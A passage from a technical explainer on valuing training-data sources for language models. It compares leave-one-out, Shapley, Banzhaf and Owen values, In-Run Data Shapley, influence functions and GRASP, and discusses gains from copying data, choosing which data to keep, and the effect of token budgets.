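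To check this shortcut, Feng's group took four models with about 7 billion parameters each, which specialised in general instructions, mathematics, coding and long documents. Four models form only 16 coalitions, so the group could compute exact Shapley values. Four test sets and four ways of combining the models gave 64 pairs of values to compare.

Feng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between leave-one-out and the exact Shapley value. The correlation between their rankings was only 0.42, so the two measures often disagreed about which model contributed more. Leave-one-out was also lower than the Shapley value in nearly every case, which Feng and colleagues attribute to redundancy, since the remaining models make up for part of what the removed model did.

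The correlation of 0.66 probably overstates how well leave-one-out would do with many sources. The leave-one-out value has a quarter of the weight in the Shapley value when there are four players, but only a thousandth when there are 1,000. Some correlation is therefore inevitable with four players, and random errors in the test scores affect both measures alike.

### When leave-one-out is good enough

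Leave-one-out is adequate for decisions about a single source, and also for dividing credit among sources that barely interact. For example, a collection of Finnish law and a collection of chess games, tested on separate questions about each, will have much the same values under leave-one-out as under Shapley.

A developer can look for interactions without extra training runs by adding up the leave-one-out values and comparing the sum with the full model's score. A sum well below the score means that substitutes dominate, as with the archives (30 against 70), and a sum well above it means that complements do. A match is weaker evidence that the sources don't interact, since the glove values add up to exactly the full score even though the gloves do interact. A more informative test is to remove two sources at once and check whether the loss equals the sum of their separate losses. With 1,000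 sources there are 499,500 pairs, so the developer would test only those that seem likely to overlap.

Merging near-duplicates before computing leave-one-out values can remove most of the error. If the two news archives count as one source, its leave-one-out value is 50 and C's is 30. These add up to 80, which is slightly too much because the two sources are complements. Splitting the 50 equally gives each archive 25, much closer to its Shapley value of 21.7 than the zero it gets without merging. This works only if someone can identify the overlaps in advance, which is easier for copied articles than for two encyclopaedias that cover the same facts in different words.

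Leave-one-out can also sometimes find bad data, because a harmful example may do damage whatever else is in the training set. Ghorbani and Zou put mislabelled examples into three datasets, trained a different kind of model on each and inspected the examples from lowest value to highest. Leave-one-out found the errors reasonably well for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, but did about as well as random inspection for the other two models. The Shapley value found the errors sooner in all three.

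Neither measure is reliable for choosing which data to keep when there is room for only some of it. In the eight-point example, the points in the largest cluster have the lowest Shapley values, so a developer who deletes the lowest-scoring points first can lose that whole cluster while the smaller ones still contain redundant points. Bai and Zhi calculate the effect of picking ten points from a large pool with ten equally important groups. Every point has the same Shapley value, so selection by Shapley value is effectively random and covers about 6.5 groups on average. Picking one point at a time, and recalculating after each choice what the remaining points would add, covers all ten. In one of their experiments with ten groups, selection by Shapley value covered 6.0 groups and the step-by-step method covered 9.7.

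## The case for reading contributions from a single training run

Leave-one-out and the Shapley value both compare the developer's model with other models, most of which nobody will train. Wang and colleagues think this is the wrong comparison for anyone who wants to explain the model people are using, such as a publisher suing over a chatbot or an engineer investigating one of its mistakes.

Wang and colleagues have two further objections. Seed noise makes retraining-based values unstable, so repeating the calculation can give the same data noticeably different scores. It is also unclear how to train the smaller models, because engineers normally adjust the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) to suit the amount of data. A developer who trains on a tenth of the sources must either keep the full model's settings or choose new ones, and the decision can change the values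 considerably.

"Data Shapley in One Training Run" still favours retraining for judging the quality of data in general, because that judgement should not depend on one random seed. To explain one model, the paper uses In-Run Data Shapley, which divides up the credit for each step of that model's training.

### One step as a game

At each training step, the developer takes a batch of documents and computes a gradient for each one, which is the direction in which the loss on that document rises fastest. The developer then moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. Let w be the parameters before the step, η the learning rate and g_z the gradient for document z.

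Wang and colleagues treat the step as a small cooperative game with the documents in the batch as players. The utility of a subset S is the amount by which the test loss would have fallen if the step had used only the documents in S:

v(S) = test loss at w − test loss at (w − η × the sum of g_z over S)

The starting point w is the same for every subset, even though all the earlier data helped to produce it. The game therefore measures how much a document helped at that moment, given what the model had already learned, rather than how the rest of the run would have gone without the document.

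A batch of 16 documents has 65,536 subsets, and a run has many thousands of steps, so trying every subset is impractical. Wang and colleagues use a Taylor expansion instead, which estimates the change in a function from its slope and curvature at the starting point. Each step moves the parameters only slightly, so the slope gives most of the answer. With g_test as the gradient of the test loss, the first-order value of document z is

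φ_z ≈ η × (g_test · g_z)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds the products. If a model had only two parameters, with a test gradient of (3, 1) and a document gradient of (2, −1), the dot product would be 6 − 1 = 5. With a learning rate of 0.01, the document would get credit for lowering the test loss by 0.05. A document whose gradient points away from the test gradient gets a negative value, because training on it raises the test loss.

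The second-order version also includes curvature:

φ_z ≈ η × (g_test · g_z) − (η²/2) × g_zᵀ H G

Here G is the sum of the gradients in the batch, and H is the Hessian of the test loss, a matrix that describes how the slope of the loss changes as the parameters move. The extra term usually lowers a document's value when other documents in the batch move the parameters in a similar direction. Both formulas give the exact Shapley value for the approximate utility without sampling subsets.

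### From steps to documents, and from documents to sources

Wang and colleagues define the utility of a training run as the sum of the utilities of its steps. By the linearity of Shapley values, a document's value is the sum of its values in every batch that included it. By their efficiency property, all the documents' values add up to the total fall in test loss, apart from Taylor approximation error.

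Within each training step, adding up the In-Run Data Shapley values of a source's documents gives the same answer as treating each source as a single player. The two methods can differ when three documents interact. If two come from source A and one from source B, sharing the interaction term equally among documents gives A two-thirds, while sharing it equally between sources gives A half. But In-Run Data Shapley's formulas contain no interactions among more than two documents. If both documents come from the same source, that source gets the whole term under either method, and if they come from different sources, each source gets half.

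### Running cost and accuracy

The obvious way to apply the formulas is to compute and compare a separate gradient for every document, which is very slow. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using the structure of the gradients. In a simple linear layer, the gradient is the product of two shorter vectors: the layer's input, a, and an error signal, b, which training has to compute anyway. The dot product of two documents' gradients is then

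(a₁ · a₂) × (b₁ · b₂)

A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 589,824 weights, but this calculation needs only two dot products of 768 numbers each. For text, it has to account for every pair of token positions in the two documents. Running the test example through the model together with the training batch provides the numbers needed from the test example.

Wang and colleagues measured training speed on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, using one graphics processor. Ordinary training handled 76.2 examples per second. Computing first-order values during training reduced this to 70.5, a loss of about 7%, and computing second-order values reduced it to 34.4. The direct method, which calculates every gradient separately, handled 4.2 examples per second for first-order values and 1.8 for second-order values. Wang and colleagues describe the faster method as more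 than 30 times as fast as the direct one, but these figures imply about 17 times for first-order values and 19 for second-order.

One test compared the first-order formula with an estimate from 1,000 random orders of a batch of 16, at one step of GPT-2's training. The typical error was about 0.0003 in units of loss. The rank correlation between the formula and the sampled values (1 would mean an identical ranking) was 0.99 at twice the learning rate and 0.79 at a learning rate far above normal. In another test, the formula predicted the utility of subsets with a rank correlation above 0.94. Adding the curvature term did not much improve this correlation.

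These tests show that the formula solves the one-step game accurately, but not that the one-step game is a good account of a whole run. Wang and colleagues also trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the update to each parameter and carries over momentum from earlier batches, while their formulas assume plain gradient descent. This mismatch is awkward because the method's main attraction is that it explains the run that took place. The developer also has to choose the test data before training begins, or save copies of the model during training and accept a rougher estimate.

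### Values for the Pile

Wang and colleagues used the method on the Pile, a public collection of text that its creators had already filtered for quality. They trained GPT-2 for 20,000 steps and found that about 16% of the training text had a negative second-order value. Some of it was plainly useless, such as long strings of repeated digits and blank documents from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. Other documents with negative values looked normal, and Wang and colleagues suspected that these differed from the test text.

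They then deleted everything with a negative value and trained again. The new model needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss. This is good evidence that the values can be used to find harmful text, but the experiment tests only one division of the data into good and bad. A method could pass this test and still rank two useful sources in the wrong order.

For a test passage about mathematics, scientific papers from arXiv received far more credit than their share of the Pile would suggest. Values also changed during training. General web pages had a positive value in the first few steps, but it soon turned negative and then approached zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that general text matters early, when the model is learning grammar and common knowledge, and that specialised text matters more later. The detailed evidence covers only one mathematical passage and the first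 10,000 steps, so the timing could differ for other subjects or much larger models.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write new texts that resembled three training passages to varying degrees. Even when a new text shared only a general topic with the original passage, that passage ranked around 140th out of 320,000 on average. A method that compares words ranked it around 20,900th. They argue that owners should therefore receive a share of the revenue even from outputs that do not copy their work. But a high rank shows only that the passage moved the model in a useful direction during training. Thousands of other passages may have done the same, so the model might have turned out much like it did without this one.

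### Two copies of one document

The first-order formula cannot account for this kind of redundancy within a batch. If a batch contains two identical documents, each one's dot product with the test gradient is the same whether or not the other is present. The utility is additive, with no interaction terms, so leave-one-out and Shapley values are equal.

Suppose each copy has a first-order value of 10 points, and the second-order version subtracts 1 point for curvature when there is only one copy. Two copies double the length of the move, which quadruples the effect of curvature, so together they are worth 20 − 4 = 16 points.

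| Approximation | One copy alone | Both copies | Leave-one-out, each copy | Shapley, each copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-order | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Second-order | 9 | 16 | 7 | 8 |

The second-order version therefore recovers some of the overlap, and the Shapley value divides it between the copies. At ordinary learning rates the correction is small, because it scales with η² while the main term scales with η. Two archives of the same news may make each other almost entirely redundant over a full run, but a single step is too short to show much of that redundancy.

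Most of the redundancy shows up over the course of training. Once a model predicts a passage well, the gradient for that passage shrinks, so a copy that arrives later gets less credit. If the first copy teaches the model everything useful and the second arrives much later, their values might be 40 and 0. The same thing happens within any one of the random orders behind the ordinary Shapley value, but In-Run Data Shapley uses only the order the developer chose.

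When a developer mixes all the sources evenly throughout training, the order may not matter much. Two duplicate archives would each supply the first copy of about half the articles and receive roughly equal credit. A thousand equal and well-mixed sources would each receive about a thousandth of the total, as they would under the ordinary Shapley value. But if the developer trains on one archive in the first month and the other in the second, the archive used first gets most of the credit for the news. This does not violate the symmetry axiom, because the two archives appear in different steps and are not interchangeable in this game, but that argument would probably not persuade the owner of the second archive.

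Holding the starting point fixed can also misplace credit between complementary sources. A source that prepares the model to learn from later data gets no credit for the later improvement. If photographs help only after the model has seen their captions, and the captions all come first, the photographs get all the credit. This correctly describes when the loss fell, but it is a questionable way to divide a licence fee.

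### Estimating leave-one-out without retraining

Other single-run methods try to estimate the effect of removing a document. Influence functions do this from the finished model:

influence of z ≈ g_testᵀ K⁻¹ g_z

Here K is the curvature of the training loss. Dividing by it roughly accounts for how the remaining training data would shift the parameters if z were removed. Directions that many examples already constrain count for less, so duplicates reduce each other's scores, as in ordinary leave-one-out. But the formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, and developers usually stop training large language models well before that.

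The calculation also needs a lot of memory. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one example's gradient takes 32 gigabytes, according to *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024). Compressing it to about 4,000 numbers in the usual way would need a matrix of 128 terabytes. Their method, LoGra, reduces the matrix to about 1 gigabyte by compressing each layer's input and error signal separately before combining them. They ran it on Llama 3 8B Instruct with a dataset of a billion tokens, and it processed data up to 6,500 times as fast as the best earlier method that could run at that size.

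Choe and colleagues checked LoGra against retraining only on smaller models (two image classifiers and GPT-2). They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained, and measured how much the results changed. They also tested whether the scores predicted the performance of models trained on different subsets of the data. LoGra was competitive with slower methods on these tests. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they checked whether the highest-scoring text resembled the model's output, which is much weaker evidence. Dai and Gifford's work on images shows that resemblance can be badly misleading.

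Influence functions also ignore the order of training, so two identical documents get the same score regardless of when they appeared. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates a trajectory-specific leave-one-out value. This is the change in the final test loss if the developer removes a document from one step and repeats every other step with the same data in the same order. The method starts with the document's gradient at that step and calculates how each later step would shrink or redirect its effect. Little of the original effect remains if later documents contain the same information.

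In the example of two copies far apart, In-Run Data Shapley gives 40 points to the first and nothing to the second. Trajectory-specific leave-one-out gives nothing to either, because removing one leaves the other in the run. A developer choosing between the methods therefore has to decide whether to credit the document that lowered the loss first or only a document whose removal would make the final model worse.

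They also differ on how influence changes during training. In-Run values shrink towards zero as the model improves. In Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, Wang, Song and colleagues found that influence was high at the very start, stayed low for a long period and then rose gradually. Late documents can have more influence because little text follows them that could replace their effect. But the scores in this comparison are divided by the learning rate, which falls late in training, so the rise in the documents' actual effect would be smaller.

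The group checked this method by retraining only a much smaller model, not Pythia-410M. On handwritten digits, the estimates for 100 examples had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the true values when the group removed an example from one pass through the data, and 0.68 when they removed it from all ten passes. In the same series of experiments, with a slightly different network, LoGra's influence functions had very little correlation with the true values.

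Wang and colleagues suggest estimating a whole source's contribution by adding up the estimates for its individual documents, but warn that this may become less accurate for large groups. One reason is redundancy, since if an archive covers each event in ten articles, the sum can be close to zero even if the archive as a whole matters a lot.

### An explicit penalty for overlap

Min, Chen and Li (2026), in *GRASP*, take on this problem by predicting the score of a whole subset of documents. Their formula starts with the sum of each document's relevance to the test, then subtracts a penalty for overlap:

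predicted score of S = the sum of relevance over S − λ × ‖the sum of u over S‖²

Each u is a short list of numbers that summarises how a document would change the model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If two documents each have a u of length 1, the squared length of their sum is 4 when the documents are identical, 2 when they push the model in unrelated directions, and 0 when they push it in opposite directions. The version Min and colleagues ran splits the penalty into several parts, each with its own weight chosen on development tasks. The weights do not transfer perfectly between tasks. On logical reasoning, weights tuned on science questions gave a rank correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.47 for weights tuned on logical reasoning itself.

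Min and colleagues tested GRASP on a model with 50 million parameters and a pool of 10 billion tokens of web text. They retrained the model on many subsets and compared the results with GRASP's predictions. The average rank correlation over five benchmarks was 0.36. TracIn, which approximates the first-order In-Run formula from a few saved copies of the model, reached 0.17. On the science benchmark, a reduced version of In-Run Data Shapley scored between 0.10 and 0.13, while GRASP scored 0.42. The comparison with GRASP is unfair because the reduced version used less data than a full run would have. Still, the test compared In-Run values directly with retraining on many subsets, and they did poorly.

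Even a rank correlation of 0.36 is modest. GRASP scored the better of two subsets higher about 62% of the time, compared with 53% for its relevance scores without the penalty and 50% for guessing. Some of the improvement doesn't come from detecting overlaps, because a control that shuffled the similarities between pairs of documents still had a rank correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.09 for relevance alone.

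The penalty mattered most when the subsets left out a lot of data, as these rank correlations from the science benchmark show:

| Share of data kept | Relevance only | Relevance and penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | −0.29 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 95% | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 99% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

With 99% of the data kept, the penalty made no difference, but at 20%, relevance alone tended to rank the subsets in the wrong order. An additive score may therefore be adequate for removing one small source, but it can be badly wrong for the small coalitions that the Shapley value also counts. GRASP's formula has only single-document and pair terms, so a developer could calculate Shapley values from it directly, much as in the second-order In-Run method. Those values would still depend on predictions for coalitions far smaller than any in the table.

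Min and colleagues also used the scores to choose training data for a billion-parameter model. The test loss was 2.964 with randomly chosen data, 2.963 with first-order In-Run values, 2.955 with second-order values and 2.942 with GRASP. On science questions, both In-Run selections did slightly worse than random choice. The gaps are small, and seed noise may account for some of them. The contrast with the 25% saving on the Pile is not surprising, since deleting the worst documents is easier than choosing the best ones, many of which may be redundant.

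## Objections to the Shapley value as a measure of contribution

More computation would reduce the errors in single-run methods that come from approximation. Other objections apply even to an exact Shapley value, calculated from models trained on every coalition. Critics object to the incentives it creates for data owners, the coalitions it counts, and its use for choosing training data.

### Copying a source to earn more

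Data owners can gain Shapley credit by submitting duplicates. Suppose two owners hold identical archives, and the model gains 40 points from either archive or from both. Each archive has a Shapley value of 20. If the first owner submits a second copy under another name, each of the three archives is worth 13.3 points, and the first owner receives 26.7. The model is no better, but the second owner has lost a third of their credit. With nine copies in total, the first owner would receive 36 points.

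Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar drew attention to this problem in *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), their design for an online market in training data. Copying can increase an owner's credit even when nobody else holds the same data. In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (2020), Han, Wooldridge and colleagues proved that under diminishing returns, submitting a second copy never lowers the owner's total Shapley value. In one of their examples, a source adds 3 points to an empty coalition, 2 on average to a coalition of one and 1 to a coalition of two, so its Shapley value is 2. With a second copy, the owner's total rises to 2.33. The owner gets credit when the first copy arrives, which tends to be earlier than a single copy would arrive, when fewer other sources are present. With enough copies, the total approaches the 3 points the source scores alone.

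Copying can also reduce the copier's credit. The photographs and captions in the earlier example scored 100 points together and nothing apart, so each was worth 50. If the owner of the photographs submits them twice, the two copies get 33.3 points between them and the captions get 66.7, because removing one copy of the photographs doesn't lower the score, but removing the captions still reduces it to zero.

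Agarwal's group proposed multiplying each Shapley value by a penalty for similarity:

penalised value of i = φᵢ × exp(−λ × the total similarity of i to the other sources)

Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is the natural logarithm of 2, each duplicate halves a source's value, so the two archives get 10 points each. If the first owner submits a second copy, each of the three archives gets a quarter of 13.3, or 3.3 points. Copying therefore lowers the first owner's total from 10 to 6.7. However, the rule violates efficiency, since it distributes only 20 of the 40 points before the copying and 10 afterwards.

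Agarwal and colleagues prove that if sellers are anonymous, no rule can both distribute the full amount and prevent sellers from gaining by copying their data. Three identical archives look the same whether they came from three owners or two. A rule that gives equal credit for identical data and distributes all 40 points must therefore give 26.7 to an owner who submitted two of the three archives.

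*Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson, 2023) adds that the penalty affects owners whose data just happens to be similar. The penalty also doesn't prevent copying out of spite. In the example, the first owner loses 3.3 points by copying but the second loses 6.7, and a competitor might accept that trade.

Falconer and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but change the utility function. In their market, sellers offer features, such as the recent output of nearby wind farms, to a buyer who wants to predict another farm's output. They train one regression model on all the features. To score a coalition, they average the model's results over the usual range of the missing features, without using the available features to guess them. The trained model puts no weight on a slightly noisy copy, so the copy earns nothing and everyone else's reward stays the same.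 This rule satisfies all four axioms for the new utility function. But it requires a model with a separate input for each seller, and a language model has no separate input for each publisher in its training data.

*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) also changes the utility function, for a market in which several parties train models together. According to Falconer's group, every seller in that market needs its own prediction problem.

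The best reply to the copying objection is that developers usually know whom they are paying. If a developer treats all of one owner's copies as a single source, the two archives return to 20 points each. Publishers that sign licences are rarely anonymous, but anonymity is common on the open web, where another site can repost a newspaper's articles. The Shapley value gives the original and the repost equal credit. Software easily finds exact copies, but reworded ones are harder to catch.

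### One publisher or several titles

A publisher can gain in a similar way without copying anything. Suppose four magazines are equally useful, and a model scores 40 points with one of them, 60 with two, 70 with three and 75 with all four. One publisher owns three and a rival owns the fourth. If the developer values each magazine separately, each gets 18.75 points, so the larger publisher gets 56.25. If the developer treats the three magazines as one source, they add 70 points alone and 35 when combined with the rival's magazine, so their Shapley value is the average, 52.5. The publisher therefore gets 3.75 more points when its magazines count as three sources instead of one.

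Merging a publisher's sources doesn't change its share of the interaction terms for pairs, but it can change its share of three-way terms. A publisher that owns two of three sources gets two-thirds of their three-way term if the developer counts its two sources separately and half if the developer merges them. Separate entries therefore raise the publisher's credit when the three-way term is positive and lower it when the term is negative. Three identical archives worth 40 points, alone or together, have a three-way term of +40, so a publisher that copied its archive to own two of them gains one-sixth of that term, or 6.7 points, from separate entries.

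Merging two sources increases their owner's credit in the earlier example of two near-duplicate news archives, A and B, and a collection of scientific papers, C, where the three-way term was −10. A publisher that owns B and C gets 48.3 points if they count as separate sources and 50 if they count as one.

The usual reply is to use the Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977. The developer sorts the sources into groups, for example by owner, then averages each source's marginal contributions over only the orders in which each group's members arrive consecutively. If B and C are in the same group, A cannot arrive between them, which leaves four of the six orders.

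| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| Average (Owen value) | 20 | 22.5 | 27.5 |

B and C together get 50 points, the same as if they were a single source. This holds for any group, so a publisher cannot raise its total by splitting its archive into more titles. An owner also cannot gain by submitting a second copy, as long as both copies are in the same group.

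The Owen value satisfies efficiency but gives up symmetry between sources in different groups. A and B make the same marginal contributions, yet B gets 2.5 points more because of who owns it. The Owen value is a probabilistic value as the term is used in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), meaning an average of marginal contributions whose weights can differ between players.

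Someone still has to choose the groups. A magazine may belong to an imprint, which may belong to a parent company. If two publishers merge, their payments can change even though their articles have not. For setting licence fees, it is sensible to group data by the party that signs the licence. A researcher who wants to know what kinds of text help a model has no equally natural choice and would do well to try more than one grouping.

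### Coalitions that nobody would train

Anyone who considers very small coalitions irrelevant can choose a semivalue that gives them less weight than the Shapley value does.

One way to compare the options is to imagine building a coalition at random. Choose a probability t, include each of the other sources with probability t, and record what source i adds to the result. Leave-one-out always uses t = 1. The Shapley value draws t evenly from the whole range between 0 and 1. The Banzhaf value, which game theorists use to measure voting power, always uses t = 1/2. Every coalition is then equally likely:

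Banzhaf value of i = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × the sum, over all coalitions S without i, of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Beta Shapley, the family of semivalues proposed by Kwon and Zou, draws t from a beta distribution with density proportional to t^(β−1) × (1 − t)^(α−1). Beta(1, 1) is the ordinary Shapley value. On average, Beta(16, 1) includes about 6% of the other sources and Beta(1, 16) about 94%.

In the example with A, B and C, archive A adds 40 points to the empty coalition, nothing to B, 50 to C, and nothing to B and C together. Its Banzhaf value is (40 + 0 + 50 + 0)/4 = 22.5, and B's is the same. C adds 20 points to the empty coalition and 30 to each of the other three coalitions, so its Banzhaf value is 27.5.

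| Rule | Weight on coalitions of 0, 1 and 2 others | A and B, each | C | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Beta(1, 4) | 1/15, 4/15, 10/15 | 9.3 | 29.3 | 48 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 22.5 | 27.5 | 72.5 |
| Shapley | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 21.7 | 26.7 | 70 |
| Beta(4, 1) | 10/15, 4/15, 1/15 | 33.3 | 23.3 | 90 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the full model's score of 70 points. The choice of weights can also change the ranking of the sources. Under Beta(4, 1), which gives more weight to small coalitions, each news archive is worth more than the scientific papers.

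The Banzhaf and Shapley values are close with three sources but can be far apart with 1,000. Nearly all the coalitions used to compute the Banzhaf value for 1,000 sources contain between 450 and 550 of the other sources. This gives tiny coalitions almost no weight, but few developers would train on half their data either. On the square-root curve used earlier for 1,000 equal sources, a source's Banzhaf value is about three times its leave-one-out value and less than a twentieth of its Shapley value. The 1,000 Banzhaf values add up to less than 5% of the model's score.

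Small coalitions matter because they are often the only ones in which a redundant source can contribute anything. If ten archives are interchangeable, each adds something only to coalitions that contain none of the other nine, and such coalitions are usually small. Brajovic and colleagues derived that when k interchangeable data points are worth u in total, each has a Shapley value of u/k and a Banzhaf value of u/2ᵏ⁻¹. Together, the ten archives would therefore receive all of u under the Shapley value but only about 2% of it under the Banzhaf value. Removing the small coalitions brings back much of the problem with leave-one-out.

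The Banzhaf value handles copying somewhat better. Han and colleagues show that, under diminishing returns, one extra copy leaves the owner's total value unchanged, assuming that a copy adds nothing once the original is present. In the example of two identical archives, the copier's total stays at 20 points, but the other owner's value falls from 20 to 10, so an owner could still copy data to hurt a rival.

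A stronger argument for the Banzhaf value is that its rankings are less affected by randomness in training. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) trained neural networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and calculated the value of each image in five runs with different random seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.856 for the Banzhaf value, 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for the Shapley value, which means that two runs ranked the same images by Shapley value in almost unrelated orders.

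The difference comes from the weights. The Shapley value gives the single largest coalition as much weight as all the coalitions of any one middle size combined, so one noisy score can have a large effect. The Banzhaf value weights every coalition equally. Wang and Jia prove that, of all semivalues, the Banzhaf value tolerates the largest worst-case error in the utilities before two clearly different data points switch order. For ten data points, their formulas give it a tolerance 16 times that of leave-one-out and about 2.7 times that of the Shapley value.

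A stable ranking is not necessarily more useful. Wang and Jia also used the values to find deliberately mislabelled examples in 13 datasets. The Banzhaf value did better than the Shapley value on eight, worse on four and equally well on one. They could run the Beta versions on only nine of the datasets. Beta(16, 1), which gives more weight to small coalitions, did better than Beta(1, 16) on eight of these and tied on the ninth, so small coalitions were more useful for finding bad data in this test, even though they may be unrealistic.

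A developer who prefers the Shapley value can also reduce noise by repeating the training runs. *SCARV* (2026) tested this on simpler scores for individual text examples, in datasets with many near-duplicates. For one set of sentences labelled by sentiment, taking the median score from five runs raised the rank correlation between repeated rankings from 0.60 to 0.84. But repeating every run takes a lot of compute when each score requires training a large model.

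### Choosing which data to keep

Developers often want to use contribution scores to decide which data to drop, but even exact Shapley values can lead to bad choices. Suppose five news archives carry the same stories and add 50 points to a model's score, whether it trains on one of them or all five. Each has a Shapley value of 10. A collection of chess games adds 12 points with or without the news, so its Shapley value is 12. A developer who has room for one source and picks the one with the highest Shapley value will keep the chess games and gain 12 points instead of 50.

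The opposite mistake is to keep redundant sources. If two identical archives are worth 60 points, together or alone, and a collection of laws adds 20, each archive has a Shapley value of 30 and the laws have a value of 20. A developer who picks the two sources with the highest Shapley values will keep both archives and score 60, when one archive and the laws would have scored 80.

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* proves a general result behind these examples. If a developer knows every source's Shapley value but nothing else about the utility function, no method of predicting which of two coalitions would score higher can do better than guessing in the worst case. This is because the Shapley value reduces the utilities of all the coalitions to one number per source, so very different utility functions can produce the same values.

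The paper gives an example with three data owners and a test in three equal parts. In one case, each owner's data covers a different part. In another, the first two owners both cover the same two parts, and the third covers the remaining part. Every owner has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases. A developer choosing two owners scores 2/3 with any pair in the first case. In the second case, the first two owners together still score 2/3, but either of them with the third owner scores 1. The Shapley values don't show which pairs score higher. The same impossibility result applies to leave-one-out and Banzhaf values.

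Brajovic and colleagues found similar problems on six datasets. When they deleted the examples with the lowest Banzhaf values until between 5% and 30% of the data remained, accuracy was lower than with random deletion in 24 of the 36 cases. They attribute this to the bias against large clusters that they showed in their eight-point example. Switching to the Shapley value does not solve this. In their simplified model, if each group's share of the training data equals its share of the test data, all points have the same Shapley value and the ranking is arbitrary.

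More accurate estimates can even give worse results. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, deleting low-valued images worked better than random deletion until about half the images were gone. After that, Banzhaf values estimated from 10,000 trained models did much worse than random deletion, while rougher estimates from 1,000 models still did slightly better.

Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that it was designed to divide credit, and that it does select data well under some conditions. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* shows that choosing the examples with the highest Shapley values gives the best possible set if every good example is at least as useful as every bad one, whatever else is in the training set, and the developer keeps exactly as many examples as there are good ones. In the paper's experiments with logistic regression, selection by Shapley value did about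 as well as random choice on clean data. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled many examples, it matched or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets.

The Shapley ranking is also reliable when each source has a fixed weight and the score depends only on the total weight of the sources in the training set. The score can have diminishing returns as the total grows, but no two sources can overlap more than their weights imply. The paper suggests fitting such a function to the coalition scores already collected to estimate the Shapley values. If the fit is poor, the ranking may be unreliable for selection, although it sometimes works anyway.

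A developer who has to delete data can instead choose the data to keep as a set. The method by Brajovic and colleagues limits the credit for helping with test examples that the chosen data already covers. With default settings, it gave the best accuracy of the methods they compared in two-thirds of the 36 cases. It still depends on estimates from thousands of small models.

For a handful of sources, a simpler option is to delete the one with the lowest leave-one-out value and then measure the rest again. In the news and chess example, this removes four of the five archives before it removes the chess games. It also finds the right pair in the example with the laws, because deleting either archive causes no loss. Recalculating the Shapley values after each deletion would not help there, because the laws start with the lowest value and would be deleted first.

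## Do real training sources replace or reinforce one another?

The choice between leave-one-out and the Shapley value matters only if real sources interact. The earlier examples of news archives, captions and chess games are hypothetical. A few studies have looked at whole sources in real language models, but most have the weakness that adding one source to a training run often means training less on the others.

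Sources of the same kind are likely to be substitutes, while sources of different kinds can be complements if a skill needs both. For example, explaining a computer program might need both code and prose. But if the total number of training tokens is fixed, adding one source also leaves fewer tokens for the others, and this effect can look like either substitution or complementarity.

### Fixed and growing token budgets

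Petty (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, trained models on mixtures of code and ordinary text in two ways. The "competitive" design keeps the total amount of data fixed, so more code means less text. The "additive" design keeps the amount of text fixed and adds code to it.

The two designs can give the same source different values. Suppose sources A and B teach unrelated skills, each with its own test. Training on 100 billion tokens of either source adds 50 points, and training on 50 billion adds 35.

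| Training data | 100 billion tokens in total | 100 billion tokens from each source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A alone | 50 | 50 |
| B alone | 50 | 50 |
| A and B | 35 + 35 = 70 | 50 + 50 = 100 |
| Interaction term | −30 | 0 |

Diminishing returns can make A and B look like either substitutes or complements, even though they have nothing in common. They look like substitutes when the total is fixed, but they might look like complements if we noticed only that the mixture scores 70 points and either source alone scores 50.

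A useful source can even get a negative leave-one-out value if it displaces data from a better one. Suppose C is worth 10 points at 100 billion tokens and 7 at 50 billion. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, A alone scores 50 and an equal mixture of A and C scores 35 + 7 = 42, so C's leave-one-out value is −8.

Letting the total fall when a source is missing avoids this problem, but then a model with more sources also gets more training, so a source gets credit for some improvement that any reasonable text would have brought. The fixed total suits a developer short of computing power, and the growing total suits one short of good text.

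Repetition can also make two sources look like complements. A small source can fill a large fixed budget only if the model reads it many times, and the model learns less on each pass. Adding a second source brings in new text and reduces the repetition.

### Nine sources of preference data

*Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) calculates Shapley values for nine sources of preference data, which developers use after the main training to shape a model's answers. Each record has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. All nine come from UltraFeedback, a public collection that draws its prompts from datasets such as ShareGPT, UltraChat and four parts of the Flan instruction dataset.

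Nine sources form 511 non-empty coalitions. For each of four base models, the smallest with 135 million parameters, Tamine and colleagues needed only nine trained models to calculate the values, one per source. They estimated the rest by assuming that a source changes the log-probability of an answer by the same amount whatever other sources the model has trained on:

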